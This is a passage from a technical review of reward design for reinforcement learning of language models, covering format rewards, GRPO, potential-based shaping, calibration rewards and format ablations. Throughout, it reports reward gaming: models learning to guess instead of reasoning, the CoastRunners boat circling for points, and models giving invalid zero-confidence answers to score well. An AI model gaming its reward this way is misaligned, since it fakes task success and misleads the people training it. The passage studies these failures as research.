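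The threshold also depends on how good the model is. If the chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the threshold for the sum drops from 0.5 to 0.03. If it falls to 0.25, guessing earns more even without a format reward. If the chance of success stays at 0.5 but the risk of a format error falls to 0.05, any weight below 5.5 is safe. A large format reward is therefore most dangerous early in training, when the model is weak and often breaks the template. That is also when designers most want to use one. *FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for reasoning about long videos, reports a model that learned this kind of guess.

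These comparisons use average reward, which GRPO does not exactly maximise because it divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. In groups of two, this division leaves only the order of the totals to matter, which can reverse the result. Suppose w is 0.1 and a group contains one guess and one attempt. The attempt scores higher if it succeeds and the guess is wrong, which has probability 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28. The guess scores higher if the attempt has a format error, or if the attempt is well formatted but wrong and the guess is right. That has probability 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.37.

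GRPO therefore favours guessing for every positive w, even though attempting earns more on average. As groups grow, their standard deviations vary less and comparing average rewards becomes accurate. The product and the conditioned reward avoid the problem at any group size, because a response in this example earns either the full reward or nothing. With either of them, attempts beat guesses by 0.28 to 0.13 in groups of two.

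### Shaping rewards and the optimal policy

Shaping rewards are extra rewards that guide a learner towards its goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which shaping rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

Their setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the learner is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, at most 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The designer adds a shaping reward F to R. The theorem says that the optimal policies stay the same if F has the form

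F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, called the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the proof in a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

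Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the original equation with R + F as the reward and Q − Φ as the solution. Subtracting Φ(s) changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. The same identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

Ng and colleagues also prove that adding any reward that isn't potential-based can make the learner's best policy a poor one for the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens their results on when potential-based rewards are the only safe addition.

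Klassen illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the rider can collect points forever by going forward and back without arriving. If the 3 points instead come from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back also loses those 3 points, and the round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally. A lecture from Brown University (2024) gives the rule of thumb that, in the undiscounted case, the shaping rewards around any loop should add up to zero. Klassen also cites a real case from 1998, in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away, and learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

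OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

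Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the circling to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. OpenAI's account points to a simpler fault, which is that the game did not directly reward progress around the course. The targets therefore served more as a substitute for the main reward than an addition to it.

When the theorem is applied to a reasoning model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Every response finishes in the same end state. Without discounting, the potential-based rewards along a response therefore add up to Φ(end) − Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. A format bonus added at the end is w for some responses and 0 for others, so it fails the theorem's condition.

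A designer could satisfy the condition by adding a reward of w when the model opens its reasoning section and subtracting w at the end. These extra rewards would sum to zero for every response, so they would not help GRPO when it uses one total score per response. Only a method that gives credit to individual tokens could benefit.

A format bonus can fail the condition without doing harm. The converse establishes only that such a bonus can change the optimal policy in some tasks, as it does for the safe guess with w = 1. Some changes are also welcome, since the designer may well want the tidier of two correct answers. A single bonus at the end of a response cannot cause endless circling like the boat's, though a reward for every tag or tool call could encourage repetition.

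### What weighted sums can miss

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that most work on training language models for several goals reduces the rewards to a single number, and that a fixed weighted sum is a standard way to do this. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises the common objection that some good compromises are not optimal for any choice of weights, and adjusts the weights during training instead.

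The argument concerns the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one goal without losing on another. Suppose three policies are available, with these invented rates of correct answers and good formatting:

| Policy | Correct | Well formatted | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 0.90 + 0.20w |
| B | 30% | 100% | 0.30 + 1.00w |
| C | 55% | 55% | 0.55 + 0.55w |

None of the three is better than another on both goals, so C is on the Pareto front, but it is never the best choice under a weighted sum. A scores at least as well as C when w is 1 or less, and B beats C when w is above 0.56.

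However, a policy can be random. A model that follows A half the time and B half the time is correct 60% of the time and well formatted 60% of the time. This is better than C on both counts, so C is no longer on the Pareto front once the model can mix policies. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states the general result that, with randomised policies, the set of attainable averages is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Weighted sums can then find every Pareto optimal policy.

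Language models sample their words at random, so the reply applies to them in principle, but two practical difficulties remain. First, at w = 0.75, A, B and every mixture of them earn 1.05, so the sum doesn't favour the even mixture over the others. A slightly lower w makes A the optimal policy and a slightly higher w makes B optimal, so a small change in the coefficient can cause a large change in behaviour. Second, training adjusts a network's parameters rather than choosing freely among all possible policies. The 2025 paper argues that the relation between parameters and rewards is far from convex, and the result about attainable averages does not rule this out.

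The dispute matters less for correctness and formatting than for goals that conflict, because a capable model can write a response that is both correct and well formatted. A length limit can conflict with correctness, since some problems need long solutions.

### Correctness plus honest confidence

A reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to admit doubt, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a mixture with a proved guarantee, called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and then its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1. The reward is

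R = c − (q − c)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality. With full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. With zero confidence, both earn 0. A right answer therefore never earns less than a wrong one.

The theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If that chance is p, the expected reward is

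p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence is q = p. Substituting q = p gives an expected reward of p², which increases with p, so a model can't gain by choosing a worse answer that is easier to judge.

Statisticians call a score that rewards honest confidence in this way a proper scoring rule. The guarantee does not extend to every mixture of correctness with such a rule. For a reward λc − S(q, c), where S is a proper scoring rule, Damani and colleagues show that the best answer wins exactly when

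S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a correctness weight of λ = 1 is just enough. With a weight of 0.5, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would get an average reward of −0.04, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, subtracts −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. This penalty has no upper limit, so no finite weight on correctness can ensure that trying to answer correctly is always the best strategy. With λ = 1, an honest answer needs about a 65% chance of being right to earn a higher expected reward than a deliberate mistake.

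Damani and colleagues tested this with a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but 0% accuracy. With the Brier score, it kept making valid predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. In a separate experiment on factual questions, they removed the correctness reward and used only the Brier score. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy again fell to zero.

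The main experiments used Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One set of runs trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so low confidence was often appropriate. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

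| Test | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, after training on HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five other datasets, after training on mathematics | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

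Calibration improved greatly in every row, while accuracy rose slightly in some and fell slightly in others. A separate classifier, trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers, came close to this calibration on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, and matched it in mathematics. But the classifier requires a second large model and was less well calibrated on the other datasets.

In these runs, Damani and colleagues added a format reward to the reward in the theorem, with the same weight as the calibration reward, so that the model would put its answer and confidence in the right places. Every well-formatted response earns the same format reward, so the theorem's ranking of those responses still holds. But when attempting the problem risks breaking the format, a safe guess could still be the better strategy. Damani and colleagues also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

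### Right, wrong or "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) uses a simpler scheme that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. A right answer earns +1, an admission of not knowing earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the best policy is to answer when p is above 50% and abstain otherwise.

GRPO turns the same rule into advantages within a group. If a group contains more wrong answers than right ones, its mean is below zero and an abstention gets a positive advantage. If right answers are more common, an abstention gets a negative advantage. A reward of −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions would not distinguish between them.

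If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tested several values of r by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to answer factual questions using retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
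| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold made the model abstain more, as the formula predicts, so it gave fewer answers, both wrong and right. The change from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with 0 abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with −1 was wrong nearly every time.

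Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the highest truthfulness score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score is the same as the average reward under this scheme, so the comparison favours it. If the score also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 against 49.2. The best value depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

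Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the TruthRL reward on a different scale, with the same 50% threshold. Both methods reached 62.1% accuracy on HotpotQA, but the calibration error was 0.31 with the abstention scheme and 0.03 with RLCR. To get the abstention scheme's figures, they had to tell the model not to abstain and ask for its confidence, which it had not been trained to give. The higher calibration error still fits the incentives, since the abstention reward teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

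### The path to the optimum

Even when the policy with the highest possible reward is always right, a less accurate policy can score higher than a more accurate one. Under the sum with w = 0.1, a policy that is right half the time and never well formatted averages 0.50, while one that is right 45% of the time and always well formatted averages 0.55. Training can therefore raise the reward while lowering accuracy.

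The product and the conditioned reward have the same weakness, because a large enough improvement in formatting can outweigh a small loss of accuracy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that this is nearly unavoidable. If two non-constant rewards rank randomised policies differently, some change of policy will raise one and lower the other.

Training can also get stuck on guessing. In the safe-guess example with w = 1, a model that practised until it succeeded 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of format errors, would earn 1.71 by attempting the problem and only 1.2 by guessing. But if training has already made attempts rare, the model gets little of the practice it needs to reach that success rate. Damani and colleagues raise a similar concern that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop trying them and so never improve.

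Two rewards with the same optimal policy can lead to different learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, adding a potential-based reward changes the updates in the same way as starting with different estimates of each action's value. Good starting estimates can greatly shorten training without changing the optimal policy.

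*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise points out that the theorem behind RLCR assumes training reaches the global optimum, so the reward gives the right incentive but doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. Two other groups compared RLCR with training on correctness alone and found larger accuracy losses than Damani and colleagues did. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics, and Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained one.

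| Comparison, average accuracy in mathematics | Correctness reward only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% |

The smaller differences could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the 7.4-point loss on the Llama model. The average that Ma and colleagues report also doesn't show the drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition with only 30 problems. Asking for a confidence score may itself explain part of the lower scores, since their correctness-only model averaged 60.4% when it did not have to state one.

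Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a conflict between gradients, the directions in which each goal pushes the model's parameters. Suppose the model is overconfident and its more confident responses are also more often right. Making right answers more likely then raises its average confidence, while improving calibration requires lowering it. The derivation may overstate this conflict because it treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, when rising accuracy would also narrow the gap between the two. To avoid the conflict, they apply the correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The model trained this way averaged 60.8%.

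Models do not always exploit a flawed reward. Damani and colleagues also trained a model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic score, which can reward deliberate mistakes. Training did not collapse as it had in the toy task, and the model reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. They suggest that whether a model finds the exploit depends on the data and the model's size.

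## Experiments with and without a format reward

Researchers test the effect of a format reward by training the same model with and without it, a comparison called an ablation. Published ablations have produced conflicting results. In one, training collapsed when the researchers enforced a format, and in another it collapsed when they stopped rewarding one.

Some of these experiments start from a base model, which has only learned to predict text and often fails to follow formatting instructions. Others start from an instruction-tuned model, which has already learned to follow requests.

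### Mathematics problems

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO, each on about 8,000 school and competition problems. Their usual reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the format. With this reward, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

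They also trained these two models with a reward of −1 for any response that did not put its final answer in a LaTeX box. Llama's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen followed the format from the start, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models can't yet follow the format, so the penalty discourages correct reasoning. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, two give a wrong answer in a box, two give the right answer without a box, and four are neither boxed nor correct. With the correctness reward, the two right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six responses get −0.58. With the penalty, each boxed wrong answer scores 0 and each of the other six responses scores −1, so the boxed wrong answers get +1.73 and the right answers get −0.58.

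This explains Llama's collapse better than Qwen's decline, since a model that nearly always boxes its answers rarely incurs the penalty. The penalty may have fallen mainly on long responses that reached the length limit before boxing an answer. In a group with four right answers, three boxed wrong ones and one unfinished response, the unfinished response gets −1.98. With the correctness reward it would get −1, the same as any other failure. Extra pressure against long responses would fit the shorter reasoning, but this is only a conjecture.

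In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also argue against format rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of up to 32 billion parameters with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older than the related GRPO and uses a second network to predict rewards. The models learned the required format early in training without a separate reward for it.

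Hu and colleagues conclude that such a simple reward is both sufficient and optimal. The run supports the claim that it is sufficient. To support the claim that it is optimal, they mention preliminary experiments in which more complicated rewards proved unnecessary, and they compare their model with one that DeepSeek trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base. Their model scored higher with a tenth as many training steps, but DeepSeek used GRPO and its own training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format reward.

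Their set-up also made the format unusually easy to learn. The prompt describes the template and ends with the tag that opens the reasoning section, so the model starts inside the template. The reward function reads only the text between the answer tags, so the outcome reward implicitly requires the model to use those tags.

A correctness reward that requires a particular format can teach that format only if the model sometimes succeeds. Hu and colleagues removed problems with a pass rate of zero and sampled 64 responses per prompt. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 responses, but only a 15% chance in eight. The reward might therefore teach the format much more slowly in a smaller experiment.

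A more recent experiment in mathematics supports using a format reward. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 8,523 problems, using 13 different prompt templates. Some templates asked for tagged sections, some for an explicit check of the solution, and some for free-form reasoning. A correct answer earned 1 point, and following the template earned up to 1 more, with partial credit for each required tag regardless of order.

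When Lu and colleagues removed the format reward but kept the 13 templates, the model largely ignored the instructions and wrote free-form solutions. Its accuracy was consistently lower, and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps. With the format reward, the model was still improving after 2,000 steps, although training could still collapse if it went on long enough.

The format reward may have helped by making the model use the different templates. Lu and colleagues believe this variety keeps the model from overfitting to one prompt. In their comparisons, two methods that used a single template collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, so the mixed templates added little stability when the model could ignore them. The experiment does not show that a format reward would help a model trained with only one template.

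### Search and tool agents

A model that uses tools needs the correct format for its tool calls to work. A search agent, for example, writes a query between two tags, and the software runs the search and inserts the results. If the tags are wrong, the software doesn't run the search.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, ran the largest set of matched comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, in base and instruction-tuned versions, with both PPO and GRPO. With c and f again scoring correctness and formatting as 0 or 1, their reward is equivalent to

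R = (1 − λ)c + λf

They set λ to 0.2 for the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models and to 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter models. This makes the format reward 0.25 and 0.67 times the reward for a correct answer, respectively. The table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets, without and then with the format reward.

| Size and algorithm | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
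| 3B, PPO | 30.3% → 38.9% | 32.5% → 33.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2% → 38.2% | 33.6% → 31.9% |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1% → 43.4% | 38.5% → 37.0% |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0% → 42.0% | 39.6% → 37.8% |
| 14B, PPO | 47.9% → 45.9% | 43.3% → 45.6% |
| 14B, GRPO | 46.2% → 49.1% | 44.6% → 47.1% |

Jin and colleagues write that the format reward consistently improves performance, particularly for base models. Their results support the claim about base models better than the claim of consistency. Five of the six base models improved, and the average change across all six was +4.0 points. Only three of the six instruction-tuned models improved, and the average change for that group was +0.1 points. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the three gains of 7 points or more.

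The format reward probably made the 3-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO better at searching, and not only at putting its answer in the place that gets scored. The model's average accuracy rose from 48% to 50% on the three datasets of simple factual questions, and from 17% to 31% on the four datasets whose questions require several facts. If the model had only learned where to put its answer, accuracy on the simple questions should have risen about as much. However, longer responses offer more chances to break the template, so better formatting could explain some of the difference.

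The format reward was not enough for every model that struggled with the format. Jin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, under the same conditions as the Qwen base model with the format reward. This model rarely called the search engine early in training, which they attribute to poor instruction following. It reached 34.4% with PPO, but its GRPO run collapsed and ended at 10.0%.

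Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, obtained a more uniform result with a model that writes both the search queries and the search results from its own memory, so no outside software checks the tags. Their reward has the same form as Jin and colleagues', with λ = 0.1. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, and the format reward raised accuracy on all the tests. Without it, responses became drastically longer. They suggest that the template keeps the reasoning organised, and that without it the model uses less of its stored knowledge.

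Several other ablations support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. One is from *DeepDive* (2025), which trains agents for difficult web searches. It reports that accuracy stayed near 8% without a strict format reward, but rose steadily with one and remained about two points higher. The test had 266 questions, so two points is about five questions. The gap persisted across checkpoints, but these are not independent evidence because they come from the same runs and answer the same questions.

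*MCP Bridge* (2025), which describes software that connects language models to outside tools, compares a reward for choosing the right tool with a format reward for writing the call correctly. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached an F1 score of 68.6% with the tool-choice reward alone, and 73.4% with either the format reward alone or both rewards. F1 combines the share of the model's choices that were right with the share of the right tools that it chose. Each figure is the best result from several training algorithms, which makes small differences unreliable.

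In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), removing the format reward made product recommendations somewhat worse and invalid outputs more common. Removing the reward for good recommendations did more damage. Verma saw a more severe failure after removing every auxiliary reward from an agent's training. The agent called its tools over and over, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. Because Verma removed all the auxiliary rewards at once, we can't tell from this run what a format reward would have contributed.

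### Templates that require work and templates that don't

In two of the studies, the model learned to skip most of its work, in one because of the format reward and in the other because there was no format reward.

The system that He and colleagues built answers questions about long videos. At each turn it can request frames from part of the video, look up the frame number for a given time, or give its answer. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision model these actions with 2,392 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO. When they included a format reward, the number of actions fell quickly early in training. The model had learned the safe guess described in the previous section, because answering at once earned the format reward and each action risked a format error.

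He and colleagues blame the size of the format reward, which they describe as comparable to the accuracy reward. However, the ablation only compares training with and without the format reward, so a smaller one might have been harmless. They left it out because their software already stops any attempt that contains an invalid action, and a stopped attempt can't earn the accuracy reward.

*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to judge which of two responses is better. The model first picks the criteria that matter most and notes possible problems. In a second turn, it re-reads the responses with those problems in mind and gives its verdict. A correct verdict earns 0, a wrong one −10, and any departure from the format −100. Because there are only two responses, a guess is right about half the time. When Jiao and colleagues removed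 the format checks, the model skipped the reasoning and gave only a verdict, and its scores fell.

The difference comes from what each template required. The format reward made it safer for the video model to skip the work, because an immediate answer could satisfy its template. The judge's template required a written analysis, so the judge would lose the format reward if it skipped the work. A designer can check for this before training by working out the shortest response that would earn the full format reward.

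The penalty of −100 also shrinks the difference in advantage between right and wrong verdicts when a group contains a malformed response. In a group of eight with four right verdicts, three wrong ones and one malformed response, the advantages are +0.51, +0.20 and −2.62 respectively, so GRPO reinforces the wrong verdicts too. The gap between right and wrong is only 0.31, compared with 2 in a well-formatted group with four of each. Training therefore concentrates on the format until the errors disappear, and then on the verdicts. Jiao and colleagues intend something like this, since they describe the reward as a curriculum that puts the format first.

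### Why the results conflict

The table lists the rewards for the four possible kinds of response in each study that fully specifies its reward. The values for Lu and colleagues assume a template with tags, and "badly formatted" in their case means that the response has none of the tags.

| Study | Right, well formatted | Right, badly formatted | Wrong, well formatted | Wrong, badly formatted | Result with the format reward |
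|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Worse |
| Jiao and colleagues | 0 | −100 | −10 | −100 | Better |
| Lu and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Better |
| Jin and colleagues, 3B and 14B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | Better for most base models, mixed for the others |
| Fan and colleagues | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | Better |

In GRPO, the choice between a format bonus and a format penalty matters only when the penalty replaces the whole reward. Zeng and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues both used such a penalty and got opposite results, so the penalty alone can't explain the conflict.

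A format reward seems to matter when a model often breaks the format. *Search-P1* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent in three ways: with no format reward, with a strict rule that gave zero reward for any violation, and with a softer reward that responded gradually to violations. Under the strict rule, the agent made so many formatting errors that it received almost no reward early in training. Accuracy rose fastest with the soft reward. Only the treatment of format varied, so this is the most direct evidence that the form of a format reward matters. The paper also reports a higher training reward for the soft version, but that comparison is less informative because the versions give different rewards for the same response.

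Jin and colleagues varied λ, the size of the format reward, for the 7-billion-parameter base model while keeping everything else the same. A small format reward had little effect, and a very large one lowered final accuracy. A larger λ also made the training reward rise faster, partly because correct formatting then adds more to that reward. The sweep used PPO, which doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation. The results therefore don't show how much λ matters in GRPO, where this division cancels λ whenever all the answers in a group are wrong.

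The size of the format reward doesn't explain why it helped in some studies and failed in others. A format reward as large as the accuracy reward helped the model that Lu and colleagues trained, but one of comparable size apparently led the video model to stop using its actions. Lu and colleagues' model could earn the format points with a few tags and still attempt the problem in full, so it had little to gain from a safe guess.

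The effect of a format reward may depend on how well the model already follows the format. The best evidence comes from Jin and colleagues' experiments, which compared base and instruction-tuned models of the same size, trained with the same algorithm and questions. The base models gained much more from the reward on average, as one would expect if it mainly teaches a skill that the instruction-tuned models already have. But instruction tuning changes more than formatting, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate this cause. Differences in formatting skill also don't explain why the format reward helped so consistently in Fan and colleagues' experiments, which included instruction-tuned models.

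Zeng and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since Llama, the weaker of the two at following the format, suffered sooner. The two findings are consistent if the effect depends on the starting model and the form of the reward. A model that often breaks the format can learn the most from a modest bonus, which still ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it is also harmed most by a penalty that cancels the reward for its right answers. The Qwen3 models that Jiao and colleagues trained had already learned to follow instructions, so the penalty probably cancelled the reward for only a few right verdicts.

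Whether a format reward helps seems to depend less on the number of steps in a task than on whether the model can earn the reward without taking those steps. Format rewards helped most of the search and tool agents, but they clearly did not help the video model, although its task also has several steps. Lu and colleagues saw a benefit even on ordinary mathematics problems. No study here trained the same model on matched one-step and many-step tasks, so differences in models and rewards could also explain these results.

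Runs "without a format reward" differ in whether other software still enforces the format. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a correct answer outside the tags received no reward. In the video system, an invalid action ended the attempt. In Zeng and colleagues' run without the penalty, the reward depended only on correctness. Fan and colleagues removed their format reward in a setup that had no search engine to ignore badly written queries.

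Enforcement of this kind may make a separate format reward unnecessary, as Hu and colleagues found, but not always. A real search engine also ignored malformed queries from Jin and colleagues' base models, yet most of those models still improved with a format reward. The reward may have helped by rewarding correctly formatted queries before the models could turn search results into correct answers.

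None of these studies varies enforcement alone. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, a right answer without a box loses its point and also incurs a penalty. A run that gave such answers 0 instead of −1 would separate the two effects. Another run could train the same Llama base model with a bonus of 0.1 for boxing the answer, while still accepting right answers without a box. If training remained stable, that would suggest that the penalty, rather than the attempt to teach the format, caused the collapse.

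## Experiments that reward format without checking the answer

The experiments in the previous section rewarded correct answers in every run and varied only the format reward. Other researchers have removed the reward for correct answers. If accuracy still rises, the improvement can't have come from rewarding correct answers.

A format reward can favour right answers without checking them. For example, a response that rambles until it reaches the length limit has neither a box nor an answer. Suppose a group of eight has four right answers in boxes, two wrong answers in boxes and two unfinished responses. If the reward pays only for the box, each boxed response gets an advantage of +0.58 and each unfinished one gets −1.73. The four right answers then average +0.58, and the other four responses average −0.58. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a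 random reward removes even this indirect information.

### Format and length as substitute signals

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with three different rewards. The first paid 1 for a correct answer. The second paid 1 for a properly formatted response, which had to contain a valid mathematical expression but not the right one. The third added a length reward to the format reward. If x is the length of the response as a share of the maximum, the length reward is

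1 − (1 − 2x)² for x up to 0.5, and 1 − 2(2x − 1)² above that.

It rises from 0 to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. The total reward for a badly formatted response is never more than 0.

They trained models with each reward on two problem sets, DeepScaleR and MATH. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 and the average over AIME 2024, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and AMC 2023 (an easier competition than AIME).

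| Reward | AIME 2024, after DeepScaleR | AIME 2024, after MATH | Average, after DeepScaleR | Average, after MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Correctness | 26.7% | 26.7% | 53.0% | 52.1% |
| Format only | 26.7% | 26.7% | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| Format and length | 33.3% | 40.0% | 56.8% | 55.7% |

For the first 15 steps, the format reward raised accuracy as fast as the correctness reward did, and these steps accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. Accuracy then levelled off, as one would expect once nearly every response earns the full format reward.

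The model trained on format and length scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, solving 12 of 30 problems, while the model trained on correctness solved 8. On the other two tests, it tied with the correctness-trained model or did slightly worse, so its higher average comes entirely from four AIME problems. The results are good evidence that a model can improve greatly without having its answers checked, but weaker evidence that format and length make a better reward than correctness.

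Xin and colleagues compare the base model to an excellent student with poor exam habits, and their other measurements support this. Given 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 at least once, and the model trained for correctness solved 94.4%. On this test, training mainly made the model more likely to succeed on the first attempt.

### Format-only, random and wrong-answer rewards

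Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the same base model with rewards that tell it little or nothing about correctness. Their format reward paid for any box that wasn't empty, and their random reward was a coin flip for each response. For the wrong-answer reward, they selected problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and paid only for that wrong answer. A fourth reward paid for agreeing with the untrained model's most common answer, right or wrong. MATH-500 accuracy started at 49.4% and changed as follows over 300 steps:

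| Reward | Accuracy after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 63.2% | 13.8 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 |

The results depended heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one. Two OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat with format-only, random and wrong-answer rewards, and gained substantially only when the reward checked for correct answers. Llama models generally gained little or got worse with the uninformative rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the benefit disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. Rewards that didn't use correct answers changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

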